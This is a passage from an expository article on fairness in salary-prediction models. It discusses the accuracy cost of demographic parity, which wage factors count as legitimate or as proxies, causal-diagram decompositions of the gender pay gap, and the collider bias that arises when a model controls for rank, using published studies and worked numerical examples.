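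The adjustment needs people's wage factors and gender but no further salary data. It works best for large employers. Chzhen and colleagues bound the expected difference between women's and men's prediction distributions at 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people from the smaller group used for the adjustment. The bound is 60 percentage points with 100 people in that group and falls to 10 points with about 3,600, though the actual difference may be much smaller.

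A more basic objection is that the method treats equal ranks as equal merit. In the market where men average 12 years of experience and women 10, it would give the average man and the average woman the same $25. Anyone who thinks the two extra years of experience deserve higher pay will prefer conditional parity.

The method also uses each person's gender to make the prediction, which some employers will want to avoid. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, constructed a rule that achieves parity without taking gender as an input, but argued against using it. Their rule adjusts each prediction according to whether the person's record looks more typical of a man or a woman. A man whose career resembles most women's therefore gets the adjustment intended for women, and vice versa.

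### Why parity must increase the error

All three methods make predictions less accurate when men and women have different average pay, and a better algorithm can't avoid this. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves a lower limit on the error. The proof of the version for averages is only a few lines long.

Let μM and μW be men's and women's average recorded pay, and let m be the average prediction, which parity makes the same for both. The average absolute error among men is at least |μM − m|, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in the average but not in the absolute error. For women it is at least |m − μW|. Going from μM to m and then to μW covers at least the distance between μM and μW, so

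men's average error + women's average error ≥ |μM − μW|

For squared errors, the sum is smallest when m is halfway between the two averages, which gives

men's average squared error + women's average squared error ≥ ½ × (μM − μW)²

At the invented firm, these limits are 4 and 8. Predicting $18 for everyone meets both exactly, because the absolute errors are 2 + 2 = 4 and the squared errors are 4 + 4 = 8. If men averaged €20 an hour and women 12% less, the European Union's average gap, the two absolute errors would add up to at least €2.40.

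Full demographic parity can reduce accuracy by more than this, because it also removes differences in spread. Zhao's general limit uses the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average absolute difference between men's and women's pay at the same rank. If three men earned 30, 40 and 50 dollars and three women earned 38, 40 and 42, the two groups would have equal average pay, but the differences by rank would be 8, 0 and 8, which average 5.33. Under full parity, the two groups' average absolute errors would therefore add up to at least 5.33 dollars.

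Zhao also warns that a minority can lose accuracy while overall accuracy hardly changes. If 80% of the invented firm's employees were men, the best common prediction would be $19.20, with an average squared error of 0.64 for men and 10.24 for women.

That conclusion depends on measuring error against recorded wages. The "error" for women is a prediction $3.20 above the wage paid by an employer who underpays them. If the firm should have paid everyone $20, a prediction of $20 is right for every employee, even though its squared error against the payroll is twice that of $18 when the groups are equal in size. Chzhen and colleagues likewise say that the market salary in their example "might be discriminatory". Zhao's theorem still holds, but it doesn't show that the lost accuracy was worth having.

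This reply applies only to the unfair part of the gap. In the market with a $4 gap, about half of the gap was associated with women having two fewer years of experience, and parity removes that half too. People who think experience should be rewarded will count this as a real error, while people who blame employers for the missing years will not. The theorem uses only the two groups' pay, so it gives the same limit under either view.

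### The cost in US census wages

The limit doesn't show whether the loss of accuracy is large compared with the errors a wage model already makes. Shi, Xie and colleagues measured this loss in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction* (October 2026). They used census records distributed by the data project IPUMS to predict the logarithm of hourly wages in six periods from 1980 to 2011–2015. The sample was White employees aged 18 to 65 who worked at least 30 hours a week. The wage factors were education, age and region, along with gender and some combinations of these.

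The researchers added a penalty that grows with the square of the gap in average predictions, rather than requiring the averages to be equal. A number λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight. They also tried a version that penalized differences between four age groups.

| Penalized difference | λ | Reduction in predicted gap | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4 | 66.1% | 2.75% |
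| Gender | 20 | 90.7% | 5.18% |
| Age | 4 | 47.5% | 2.85% |
| Age | 20 | 81.7% | 8.28% |

In the gender results, the added error grows with the square of the reduction in the gap. With equal numbers of men and women, the model can shrink the gap by D by lowering every man's prediction by D/2 and raising every woman's by D/2, which adds D²/4 to the average squared error. Going from a 66.1% to a 90.7% reduction should therefore multiply the added error by 1.88, as it did. By the same rule, removing the whole gap would add about 6.3% to the squared error, and removing half of it would add about 1.6%.

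The size of the reduction depends little on the wage data. With equal numbers of men and women, the penalty leaves a share of the gap equal to 1/(1 + λ/2), whatever the original gap was. At λ = 4 that share is 33%, and the reduction in the six periods was always between 65.4% and 66.6%. The increase in squared error varied much more, from 8.40% in 1980 to 1.25% in 2011–2015.

Most of that fall reflects a smaller gap. Moving from no penalty to the heaviest one at first changed the coefficient on being female by 0.375 in log pay, and later by only 0.176. Because the added error depends on the square of the gap, this alone would have reduced it from 8.40% to about 1.9%. The rest of the fall probably comes from wages becoming harder to predict, since the same added error is a smaller percentage of a larger total error.

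The percentages are also low because the model's errors were already large, since it had no information on occupation, employer or actual work experience. The same adjustment would increase the error of a more accurate model by a larger percentage.

### Why the coefficient on being female changed sign

The coefficient on being female changed sign as λ rose from 1 to 4. Shi and colleagues don't explain this in the main text, but it follows from how the penalty works.

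In the market where experience was the only wage factor, the single regression's $4 gap consisted of about $2.10 from the gender indicator and $1.90 from men's two extra years. The penalty applies to the whole $4. Changing the gender coefficient and leaving the reward for experience alone reduces the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Once the gap falls to $1.90, the gender coefficient is zero. Any further reduction requires a positive coefficient, which reaches +1.90 at full parity.

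The census model probably behaved the same way. The coefficient on being female changed more than any other in all six periods. When it reached zero, the remaining gap came from the model's other terms, and a heavier penalty offset them by raising women's predicted pay. If the combinations of factors included gender, the coefficient describes only women in the reference group, for example the youngest, and could reach zero earlier.

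A positive coefficient means the model predicts higher pay for a woman than for a man with the same recorded factors, at least in the reference group. Demographic parity and conditional parity therefore conflict whenever men and women differ in a factor that affects pay. Supporters of demographic parity can argue the extra amount compensates for disadvantages in those factors, while critics can call it unequal pay for equal qualifications.

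Shi and colleagues also predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, using a well-known census extract called Adult and leaving sex out of the predictors. Their heaviest penalty reduced the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions by 41%, while the accuracy of a logistic regression fell by 1.2 percentage points. Because the model didn't use sex, it could not adjust for it directly. Among the five numerical factors they examined, the coefficient on weekly hours changed most, so working long hours raised the predicted chance of high pay by less for everyone, including women.

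The method shrinks pay differences between groups whether or not they are fair. Workers in their forties had a coefficient of 0.484 in log pay relative to the youngest group without a penalty, and 0.134 with the heaviest age penalty. Many people would regard part of that age premium as a reward for experience, but the method reduces it just as it reduces the pay gap between men and women.

### Allowing part of the gap to remain

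Closing the last part of the gap reduces accuracy the most, so an employer might accept approximate parity. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, October 2026) lets the user choose how far apart the groups' prediction distributions may be. For two groups and squared error, it derives exact rules for three ways of measuring that distance. Each rule keeps the weighted average of the two groups' predictions at every rank and changes only the difference between them.

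The predictions of 30, 40 and 50 for men and 24, 32 and 40 for women differ by 6, 8 and 10 dollars. The next table shows how much of these differences remains if the user halves the permitted distance under each measure.

| Rank within gender | Original difference | Limit on the average difference | Limit on the root-mean-square difference | Limit on the largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
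| Lowest | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Middle | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Highest | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

A limit on the average difference subtracts the same amount from the difference at every rank, and removes any difference smaller than that amount. A limit on the root-mean-square difference shrinks all differences by the same proportion. A limit on the largest difference reduces those above the cap to the cap and leaves the rest alone. If the two groups are the same size, women's predictions rise by half of each reduction. The lowest-ranked woman then gains $2 under the limit on the average and 50 cents under the limit on the largest difference, while the highest-ranked woman gains $2 and $2.50 respectively. The choice of limit therefore determines whether low-paid or high-paid women benefit more.

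Wang and colleagues tested the method on the incomes of 207,019 Californian adults in 2018. They compared White with non-White adults and treated sex and marital status as ordinary predictors, so the results don't measure how much gender parity would reduce accuracy. The original model accounted for 58.2% of the variation in log income. Aiming for exact parity reduced this by 0.78 percentage points and removed more than 90% of the difference between the groups' predictions in new data. Allowing about half of the original difference recovered about 61% of the lost accuracy.

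The squared-cost rule would suggest a recovery of 75%. Part of the discrepancy arises because the method rebuilds each prediction from an estimated rank, which adds some error. In simulations with two groups, halving the permitted distance removed almost half of the difference with about a quarter of the full loss of accuracy, as the rule predicts.

Wang and colleagues compared White, Black and Asian adults and found the largest difference between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance. An audit that compared each group only with White adults would have missed it. A pay audit could likewise miss the largest gap if it compared every group of women only with White men.

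### Real pay data and constructed benchmarks

Researchers often compare fairness methods on datasets where they constructed the sensitive attribute themselves. In July 2026, Petrulionyte and colleagues introduced a semi-synthetic benchmark based on 21 public regression datasets. They chose tasks where the sensitive attribute accounted for a noticeable part of the predictions, so that removing its influence would make a difference.

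Their method penalizes the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute. For two groups of equal size, this variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their average predictions, so the penalty is essentially the one in the census experiment. The method extends this penalty to neural networks and to attributes made up of many continuous measurements. The method matched or improved on earlier methods' trade-offs between accuracy and equal averages on the benchmark and on a crime dataset with ten observed demographic measurements.

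Such a benchmark is a good test of how much accuracy a method loses to achieve parity, but it is less informative about what that loss means for pay. When researchers construct the attribute, no employer used it to set wages, so the recorded outcomes can serve as the truth and any added error is a real loss. In payroll data, gender may have influenced the recorded wages, so some of the added error may be a correction for that influence. To measure a salary model's error against fair pay, researchers would have to simulate a payroll and set the fair wages themselves, which means deciding in advance which wage factors are legitimate.

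## What makes a wage factor legitimate, and what makes it a proxy?

Anyone who tests a payroll for fairness, or simulates a fair one, needs a list of legitimate wage factors. People use at least four standards to justify these lists, and a factor can meet one standard but fail another.

### Four standards

The most common standard is that a factor is legitimate if it is relevant to productivity, meaning that it makes the work more valuable to the employer. American discrimination law has a related idea, *business necessity*, that sometimes allows an employer to use a factor related to gender because the business needs it.

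Another standard is whether people chose the factor freely. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, illustrate it with well-known admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If everyone is free to choose a department, one can argue that this difference needs no correction.

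Under a stricter standard, a factor is legitimate only if earlier discrimination did not shape it. Factors that fail this test are called *tainted variables*. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gives employment history as an example. It can look like evidence of qualifications even when previous employers discriminated in hiring or women did more of the unpaid care, because neither appears in the data.

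The last standard is the employer's responsibility. On this view, a company has to answer for the pay differences it causes, but not for those caused by what happened before it hired the worker. For example, Southern school authorities lowered Black men's later pay by giving them poor schools. An employer who paid everyone for their skills could say that it was not responsible for the schools.

| Factor | Relevant to productivity? | Freely chosen? | Free of earlier discrimination? | Outside the employer's responsibility? |
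|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Yes, if the job uses it | Partly, since cost and access limit the choice | Not if schools treated girls worse | Yes |
| Working hours | For weekly pay, yes; for hourly pay, only if long hours make each hour worth more | Only if other hours were possible | Not if women could get only part-time jobs | Not if the employer sets the hours |
| Career breaks | Yes, if the worker lost skills or experience | Disputed when the reason is childcare | Not if a previous employer pushed her out | Yes, unless this employer caused the break |
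| Marital status | No | Usually | Mostly | Yes |

Marital status meets three of the four standards but is still hard to defend as a wage factor. This suggests that a factor must first be relevant to productivity, and that the other standards only help decide whether a relevant factor should count.

Career breaks are a harder case. Suppose a woman has five fewer years of experience than her colleagues because a previous employer dismissed her when she became pregnant. Her present employer may be right that she is less productive for now, so lower pay is legitimate by the first standard but not by the third. Part of the disagreement is about who should compensate her. Someone who applies the fourth standard can agree that she was wronged and still think that the previous employer or the state should pay.

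Whether a factor is legitimate also depends on the job. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that physical strength might be a legitimate factor in hiring for manual work but not in selecting students for an athletics programme, where it would simply favour men.

Free choice is especially difficult to establish from data. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) imagine a company that hires accountants based on a test. Older candidates do better on it, and women do better than men of the same age. But the female candidates are younger, because women tend to leave the profession earlier. The two differences cancel out, so the company hires equal shares of women and men. This may be acceptable if women leave for careers they prefer, but it could reasonably count as unfair if they leave because of bad treatment. The company's hiring data would be the same in both cases.

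### Why correlation with gender can't settle it

The invented firm that pays every man $20 and every woman $16 employs mostly men in its warehouse and mostly women in its office. A second invented firm has the same staff in the same departments, but it pays everyone in the warehouse $19.20 and everyone in the office $16.80 because the warehouse work is heavier.

Department is equally correlated with gender at both firms, and a model without a gender column makes the same predictions for both. But at the first firm department is only a proxy for gender, while at the second it affects what people earn and has a plausible connection to the work. A rule against every factor correlated with gender would exclude department at both firms, as well as experience, hours and occupation almost everywhere.

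Adding gender to the regression does distinguish the two firms, because the coefficient on office work is then zero at the first and −2.40 at the second. These coefficients show what each firm pays for, but not whether heavier work deserves $2.40 more or whether women had a fair chance of getting warehouse jobs. It is also unclear whether women had a fair chance of reaching senior ranks.

The word "proxy" has several meanings. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a proxy as something that gender influences and that is so closely correlated with gender that using it has almost the same effect as using gender. That would cover membership of a women's professional network, but not a weak clue like a hobby. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) compares definitions based on statistical association, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that no single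 one is clearly right. The differences matter in practice because a manager who rewards golf to favour men may set the same pay as a model that learned to reward golf from old salaries, but only the manager intends to discriminate.

### Leaving out too much or including too much

An auditor who leaves out a legitimate factor mismeasures the pay gap, an error called *omitted-variable bias*. Controlling for a factor that is not a legitimate reason for a pay difference is also a mistake. The legal scholar Ian Ayres called it *included-variable bias* and discussed it in *Three Tests for Measuring Unjustified Disparate Impacts in Organ Transplantation* (2005).

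Suppose an employer pays $2 an hour extra for a technical certificate, which 50% of men and 60% of women have. It also pays an allowance of $3 an hour to anyone who is the main earner in their household, as 60% of men and 20% of women are. The certificate improves a person's work, but being the main earner is unrelated to how well they work. Within each gender, having the certificate is unrelated to getting the allowance.

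| Factors the auditor controls for | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| None | $1.00 |
| Certificate | $1.20 |
| Certificate and main-earner status | $0 |

The allowance leaves women $1.20 an hour behind men on average (40 percentage points times $3), and their extra certificates offset 20 cents of that. An auditor who ignores certificates underestimates the gap between equally qualified workers. Controlling for both certificates and main-earner status removes the gap, because men and women who match on both earn the same.

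More data can reduce omitted-variable bias, but it makes included-variable bias more likely because the auditor has more factors to control for. Treating $1.20 as the right answer also assumes that the allowance is illegitimate. Someone who thinks employers should support families would accept the last row and call the second row an error.

In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2018), Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues proposed a way to reduce this problem. An analyst first uses the recorded factors to predict whatever the decision-maker is legitimately trying to achieve, then compares people for whom that prediction is the same. In data on police stops in New York City, this means comparing pedestrians who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. Jung and colleagues found that the usual method of controlling for every recorded factor could substantially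 understate racial disparities.

For pay, an auditor would predict each worker's productivity and compare the wages of men and women with equal predictions. Main-earner status would then matter only as far as it predicted productivity. The method needs an unbiased measure of productivity, so it is easier to use for Uber drivers, whose trips the company can count, than for office staff rated by a manager. It also applies only the first of the four standards, so if career breaks reduce productivity, they count as a legitimate factor whatever caused them.

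### Explainable discrimination

In *Quantifying Explainable Discrimination and Removing Illegal Discrimination in Automated Decision Making* (2013), Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders studied yes-or-no decisions, such as university admissions. They divided the difference in outcomes between groups into an *explainable* part, which comes from a legitimate factor, and an illegal remainder.

The same calculation works for pay. The explainable part of the pay gap is the gap that would arise if everyone earned the midpoint between men's and women's average pay in their department.

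- At the first firm the midpoint is $18 in both departments, so the explainable part is zero and the whole $4 gap remains.
- At the second firm the midpoints are $19.20 and $16.80. The shares of men and women in the warehouse differ by 60 percentage points, so the explainable part is 0.6 × $2.40 = $1.44, which is the whole gap.

Using each department's overall average instead would give $1.44 for the first firm too, because more of the underpaid women work in the office. The midpoint avoids this by giving both genders equal weight. Kitagawa used the same kind of average in 1955. Its result is the average of two decompositions, one using men's coefficients and the other using women's.

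The midpoint solves a statistical problem, but lawmakers or experts in the field still have to decide which factors are legitimate. If they accept department as one, the calculation doesn't account for how people came to work in the warehouse.

### Causal diagrams

To discuss how people got there, researchers use *causal diagrams*. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second, even if the other variables in the diagram stayed the same. Gender can then be related to pay in three ways:

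- A *direct effect* goes straight from gender to pay, for example when a manager offers a woman less than an identical man.
- An *indirect effect* passes through a *mediator*, a variable that gender affects and that in turn affects pay, such as years of experience.
- A *spurious effect* is an association that gender doesn't cause. Plečko and Bareinboim mention China's one-child policy, which mainly affected urban areas and shifted their populations towards men. If city jobs pay more, men will earn more on average for this reason, although being male did not make anyone live in a city.

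In a simple market without spurious effects, let M be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman:

experience = constant + 3 × M + chance

pay = constant + 2 × M + 1 × experience + chance

In a simple example, men have three more years of experience than women on average, and each year adds $1 to hourly pay. Men also earn $2 an hour more than women with the same experience. The gap is 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 dollars an hour, of which $2 is direct and $3 is indirect, through experience. There is only one way to split the gap here because a year of experience adds the same amount to women's and men's pay. When the amounts differ, the split depends on whether the analyst changes sex or experience first, just as a decomposition depends on whether it uses men's or women's coefficients.

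The next table shows how four salary models would treat this market.

| Model | Men's advantage at equal experience | Advantage through experience | Gap in average predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | $2 | $3 | $5 |
| Direct effect removed | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| Most accurate with equal averages | −$3 | $3 | $0 |
| Direct and indirect effects removed | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The third model predicts higher pay for women than for men with the same experience, to offset men's extra years. The fourth predicts the same pay for both, but because experience is the only mediator, it can't predict higher pay for more experience, even between two women.

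Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this conflict is normal. If someone draws the coefficients of a linear causal model at random, the most accurate linear predictor with equal averages will almost never have direct, indirect and spurious effects of zero. They also describe an imaginary start-up where women perform better than men and should therefore earn more, but a biased executive adds exactly that difference to men's salaries. The actual salaries then have equal averages, although the company discriminates against every woman.

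### Resolving variables and proxy variables

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use causal diagrams to state what people assume when they call a factor legitimate. A *resolving variable* is one that gender influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. If department choice is resolving, the Berkeley admissions data show no discrimination against women, who were slightly more likely than men to get in once we account for department. A *proxy variable* is one that gender influences but that we think should not affect the prediction.

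Someone has to choose whether to label a factor a resolving variable or a proxy, because the diagram doesn't distinguish them. Some factors have neither label, and Kilbertus and colleagues describe two attitudes towards them. A sceptic objects to every path from gender to the prediction unless it passes through a resolving variable, while a benevolent observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. If women work closer to home and shorter commutes go with lower pay, the sceptic wants the employer to justify using commuting distance, while the benevolent observer accepts it unless someone shows that it is a proxy.

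The choice of resolving variables can change the measured gap considerably. *Distributional Random Forests* (Ćevid, Michel and colleagues, 2020) analysed about a million full-time employees in a 2018 US census survey. Women's median hourly pay was 17% lower than men's. The researchers treated every recorded wage factor as resolving, including job type, education and number of children. They estimated what women would earn if employers paid them like men with the same characteristics, and women's actual median was 11% below that estimate. With no resolving variables the gap would be 17%, and an analyst who accepts only some of the factors could report a different figure again.

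A factor that isn't resolving can stay in the model if it is adjusted, as in Plečko and Meinshausen's method. The method gives a woman with more education than 60% of women the education level of a man with more education than 60% of men, while resolving variables keep their recorded values. In the market with the $5 gap, a woman with 10 years of experience would count as having 13, so the model could still reward experience among women. If no variable is resolving, the method produces demographic parity. It assumes that a woman would have held the same rank among men, which Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge is impossible to test.

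Deleting a proxy from a salary model is enough only if the proxy doesn't influence any other factor in the model. Suppose managers give people with female-sounding names ratings half a point lower for the same work, and the model adds $2 for each rating point. Deleting names from the model leaves a $1 penalty in the ratings. Kilbertus and colleagues would keep the name in the model and add $1 for a female-sounding name to cancel the penalty. To test the model, they imagine giving everyone the same name, then a different one, and check that the predictions have the same distribution each time.

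### The same data can fit different diagrams

Even if everyone agrees on the labels, the data may not show which diagram is correct. Take the market where men earn $2 more directly and $3 more through experience. In a different account, employers simply pay women $5 less, and low pay leads people to leave their jobs sooner:

pay = constant + 5 × M + chance

experience = constant + 0.5 × M + 0.5 × pay + chance

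Men still have three more years of experience (0.5 + 0.5 × 5). If the chance variation is normally distributed and has the right size, these equations generate exactly the same data as the first pair, so a regression would give the same coefficients of 2 and 1. But now the whole $5 is a direct effect, and experience explains none of it. A single payroll can't show which pair is right, but records that follow people over several years might, by showing whether low pay came before or after the lost experience.

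Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the observed data can always determine whether a prediction contains discrimination that no resolving variable accounts for. Their proof relies on a special case in which some effects cancel out exactly. They argue that this case isn't far-fetched, because people who design predictors often aim for such cancellation.

### A salary predictor for government employees

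*Causal Fairness Analysis* applies these ideas to 2018 census data on US government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. Plečko and Bareinboim estimated the three effects, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Effect | What it passes through | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | No recorded factor | $9,980 ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | Marital and family status, education, work-related information | $5,126 ± $778 |
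| Spurious | Age, race, nationality | −$1,675 ± $955 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to more than the raw gap because the spurious effect offsets part of them. The direct effect is essentially the unexplained gap under a causal name, and it includes the influence of any mediator missing from the data. The data scientist in the example therefore goes too far in taking it as evidence that the government treats women differently from similar men.

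Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, then imagined that the government wanted a tool to set new employees' salaries. Using the same kinds of factors, they trained neural networks to predict the logarithm of salary with every combination of the three effects removed. The accuracy lost by removing one effect can depend on which others are already gone, so they averaged the loss over all six possible orders of removal.

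Removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy more than removing the direct or spurious effect, probably because education and job information predict salaries well. Removing either the direct or the indirect effect narrowed the gap substantially, but removing the direct effect narrowed it the most relative to the accuracy lost. The imaginary team therefore chose the model without a direct effect.

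This ratio helps an employer who has already decided that both effects are unfair and wants to know where to start. It can't show which effect is unfair, because an indirect effect that results from discrimination would be unfair even if it were expensive to remove.

That decision has to come from outside the method, because Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure takes the list of factors covered by business necessity as an input, along with the data and the diagram. In the government example, the data scientist decides that spurious effects are acceptable and tests the indirect effect, which counts as evidence of discrimination. If she had put the mediators on the list, the procedure would have skipped that test, and the $5,126 would not have counted as evidence of discrimination.

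The simple version also accepts or rejects all the mediators together, so accepting education, which may be legitimate, would mean accepting marital status too. More detailed versions can treat the paths separately, but they require more assumptions about how the factors affect each other.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) connects the choice of legitimate factors to two fairness criteria that otherwise conflict. Allowing no path from gender to pay leads to demographic parity, and allowing every path leads to calibration. Models that allow some paths and block others fall between the two. Plečko and Bareinboim expect social consensus and the law to settle which paths are allowed. They add that an allowed path should have the same effect on predicted pay as on actual pay, which prevents a model from exaggerating a legitimate difference. But this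 assumes that current rewards are correct. If employers overpay for degrees that mostly men hold, a model that allows the path through education has to copy the overpayment.

### Can gender be separated from its effects?

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject the diagrams themselves in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). An arrow from gender to career breaks implies that the two are separate, and that either could change while the other stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of gender are instead part of what gender is as a social status. Owning property is part of what being a landlord means, rather than a result of it. Similarly, the expectation that a woman will look after children is part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society.

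If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the "direct effect of gender" at equal hours, breaks and occupation compares men with women after removing much of what makes gender matter. The $2 and $3 in the simple market would then not be separate effects of one cause. They think the analysis should start from the social meaning of gender and ask whether it is fair to treat people in a certain way given that meaning, which a causal model can't answer by itself.

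One reply is that an employer responds to signs of gender, which researchers can change. In hiring experiments, researchers often send out identical applications with male and female names. Kilbertus and colleagues separate gender from its proxies partly because changing a name is much easier to make sense of than changing someone's gender. Naftali Weinberger develops a similar point about race in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022). The reply is a good defence of direct effects at the moment of a decision, but it doesn't help much with indirect effects, because changing the name on an application can't show how a woman's schooling and career would have differed if she had grown up as a man.

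For indirect effects, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson offer a better reply in *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables* (2014). They ask how much of a racial inequality would remain if the groups had the same distribution of some other factor, such as childhood family income. The equivalent question for pay is how much of the gap would remain if women took career breaks as rarely as men. Answering it requires a good estimate of how breaks affect pay, but nobody has to imagine changing a person's gender. A government could also try to reduce the difference in career breaks, for example by providing childcare.

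Anyone who replies this way gives up the claim that gender caused the breaks and keeps only the claim that equalizing them would change the gap. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept this narrower claim and still object if an employer concluded that the part of the gap due to breaks was fair.

### When algorithms disagree about the arrows

Another objection is that, even if causal diagrams are the right tool, researchers may not be able to find the correct one. Zanna and colleagues ran three *causal-discovery* methods, which infer a diagram's arrows from patterns of association, on the Adult census extract. The outcome in that dataset is whether a person's income is above $50,000.

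| Method | Paths from sex to income |
|---|---|
| PC (Peter-Clark) | A direct path, and several through factors such as marital status and weekly hours |
| GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) | A direct path, in a diagram with far fewer arrows |
| FCI (Fast Causal Inference) | No path with every direction settled |

PC assumes that the data include every common cause of the recorded factors. FCI allows for hidden common causes, so it leaves more arrows undecided. An analyst who ran only PC could start debating whether hours are a legitimate factor, but FCI alone would not establish any path from sex for the analyst to debate.

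The three diagrams disagree, but less than it may seem. PC and GES both find a direct path, and FCI doesn't contradict them, since an undecided arrow is not evidence that no effect exists. Zanna and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration and don't claim that the diagrams are equally believable. They point out that other evidence, such as the order in which events happen, can rule out some diagrams. For example, most people finish school before they receive their current salary.

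Plečko and Bareinboim's approach also doesn't require a complete diagram. Researchers only need to sort the factors into groups, separating those that gender may affect from those it doesn't. The total indirect effect is the same whether marriage changes working hours or working hours change the chance of marrying. But the groups must still be right, and marital status is a doubtful case. If high earnings make men more likely to marry, marriage is partly a result of pay and doesn't belong among the mediators.

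Zanna and colleagues recommend that analysts publish a *Causal Card* with any claim about fairness. It would list the diagrams they considered, the factors missing from the data and the paths they treated as acceptable, and classify the finding as stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. They haven't tested whether auditors would use such cards well. For the government employees, a card could list the $5,126 alongside the decision to count marital status and education as a single group. A reader who accepts only education as a legitimate factor would then know that the figure isn't the one they need.

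## What goes wrong when a model controls for occupation or rank?

Rank is harder to judge as a legitimate wage factor than marital status. A promotion usually brings more demanding work, which an employer has good reason to pay for, but the employer also chooses whom to promote. A model that controls for rank compares people after that choice, so it can miss bias in promotions. It can even make women look overpaid at a firm that unfairly denies them promotions.

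### A firm that pays each rank equally

Suppose a firm pays senior staff $80,000 a year and junior staff $50,000. It employs 100 men and 100 women of equal ability, and it promotes half of the men but only a quarter of the women. Average pay, in thousands of dollars, is then:

- men: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65
- women: 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 50 = 57.5

The raw gap is 7.5, but it disappears once the model controls for rank, because women and men of the same rank earn the same. In the decomposition, the share of men who hold senior jobs is 25 percentage points higher than the share of women who do, and a senior job pays 30 more than a junior one. The explained part is therefore 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, and the unexplained part is zero.

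The zero is correct for pay within ranks, but women still lose 7.5 on average because of the firm's promotions. A real payroll wouldn't show why fewer women hold senior jobs, so an auditor would also need to know who applied for promotion and who turned it down.

### When ability also affects pay

Now suppose ability also affects pay. Senior staff earn 90 if they are in the more able half of the workforce and 70 if not, while junior staff earn 60 or 40 respectively. Men and women are equally able, so half of each group is in the more able half. The firm still promotes 50 men and 25 women, but it ignores ability when promoting men and chooses the women only from the more able half.

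| Average pay | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Junior | 50 | 46.7 | −3.3 |
| Everyone | 65 | 57.5 | −7.5 |

At this firm, equally able people of the same rank earn the same. Senior women earn 90 on average only because all of them are in the abler half, while only half of the senior men are. In a model without a measure of ability, senior women would appear to be overpaid by 10, and the firm might respond by giving senior men a raise.

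Junior women, by contrast, appear slightly underpaid, because two-thirds of them are in the less able half, compared with half of the junior men. A single regression with rank and a gender indicator averages the two differences and puts women about 1.4 ahead overall. The decomposition gives an unexplained gap of zero when it uses men's coefficients and an advantage of 3.3 for women when it uses women's coefficients.

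A model that included ability but not rank would recover the 7.5. It would also show that the whole difference is in the less able half, where men average 55 and women 40 because half of those men were promoted and none of those women were. The two groups faced different standards, even if one argues that the firm should have passed over the men instead of promoting more women.

### Blocked mediators and common effects

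Rank is a mediator in both versions of the example, so controlling for it removes the part of the gap that arises through promotions. This happens even with perfect data, and an auditor who wants to study only pay within ranks may remove that part on purpose.

The extra error in the ability example arises because rank is also a common effect of gender and ability. Gender and ability are unrelated in the firm as a whole but related among senior staff, because women needed more ability to reach senior rank. Researchers call such a variable a *collider*, since two arrows meet at it in a causal diagram. If ability is missing from the data, controlling for rank distorts even the comparison of pay within ranks.

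The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates colliders with American births in 1991. Smokers' babies were more likely than non-smokers' babies to have a low birth weight and to die. But among babies with a low birth weight, smokers' babies were less likely to die. A plausible explanation is that a low birth weight in a non-smoker's baby usually had some other cause, often one more dangerous than smoking.

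The textbook's simplified model has two equations, in arbitrary units:

low birth weight = smoking + other causes + chance

risk of death = smoking + low birth weight + κ × other causes + chance

The number κ (kappa) measures how dangerous the other causes are. Each unit of smoking raises the risk by 2 in total, 1 directly and 1 through birth weight. But at a given birth weight, an extra unit of smoking means half a unit less of the other causes on average. It would mean a full unit less if chance didn't also affect birth weight. The coefficient on smoking after controlling for birth weight is therefore 1 − κ/2. If κ is 6, the coefficient is −2, and smoking appears to protect babies.

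The same equations describe promotion if we replace smoking with being a man, low birth weight with rank, and the other causes with ability. If employers favour men in promotions, men at a given rank have lower ability on average than women at that rank. If ability affects pay strongly enough, men then seem underpaid for their rank even when employers also favour them in pay.

Wage data can have this problem before an analyst controls for anything, because they cover only people with jobs. People turn down jobs that pay less than they are willing to accept. If this keeps more women than men out of work, the women in the data are a more select group. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a check by the economists Casey Mulligan and Yona Rubinstein, who looked at a group in which nearly everyone works, such as highly educated, unmarried people. A gender pay gap remained, so selection into employment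 can't be the only reason for it.

### What a causal reading of the decomposition requires

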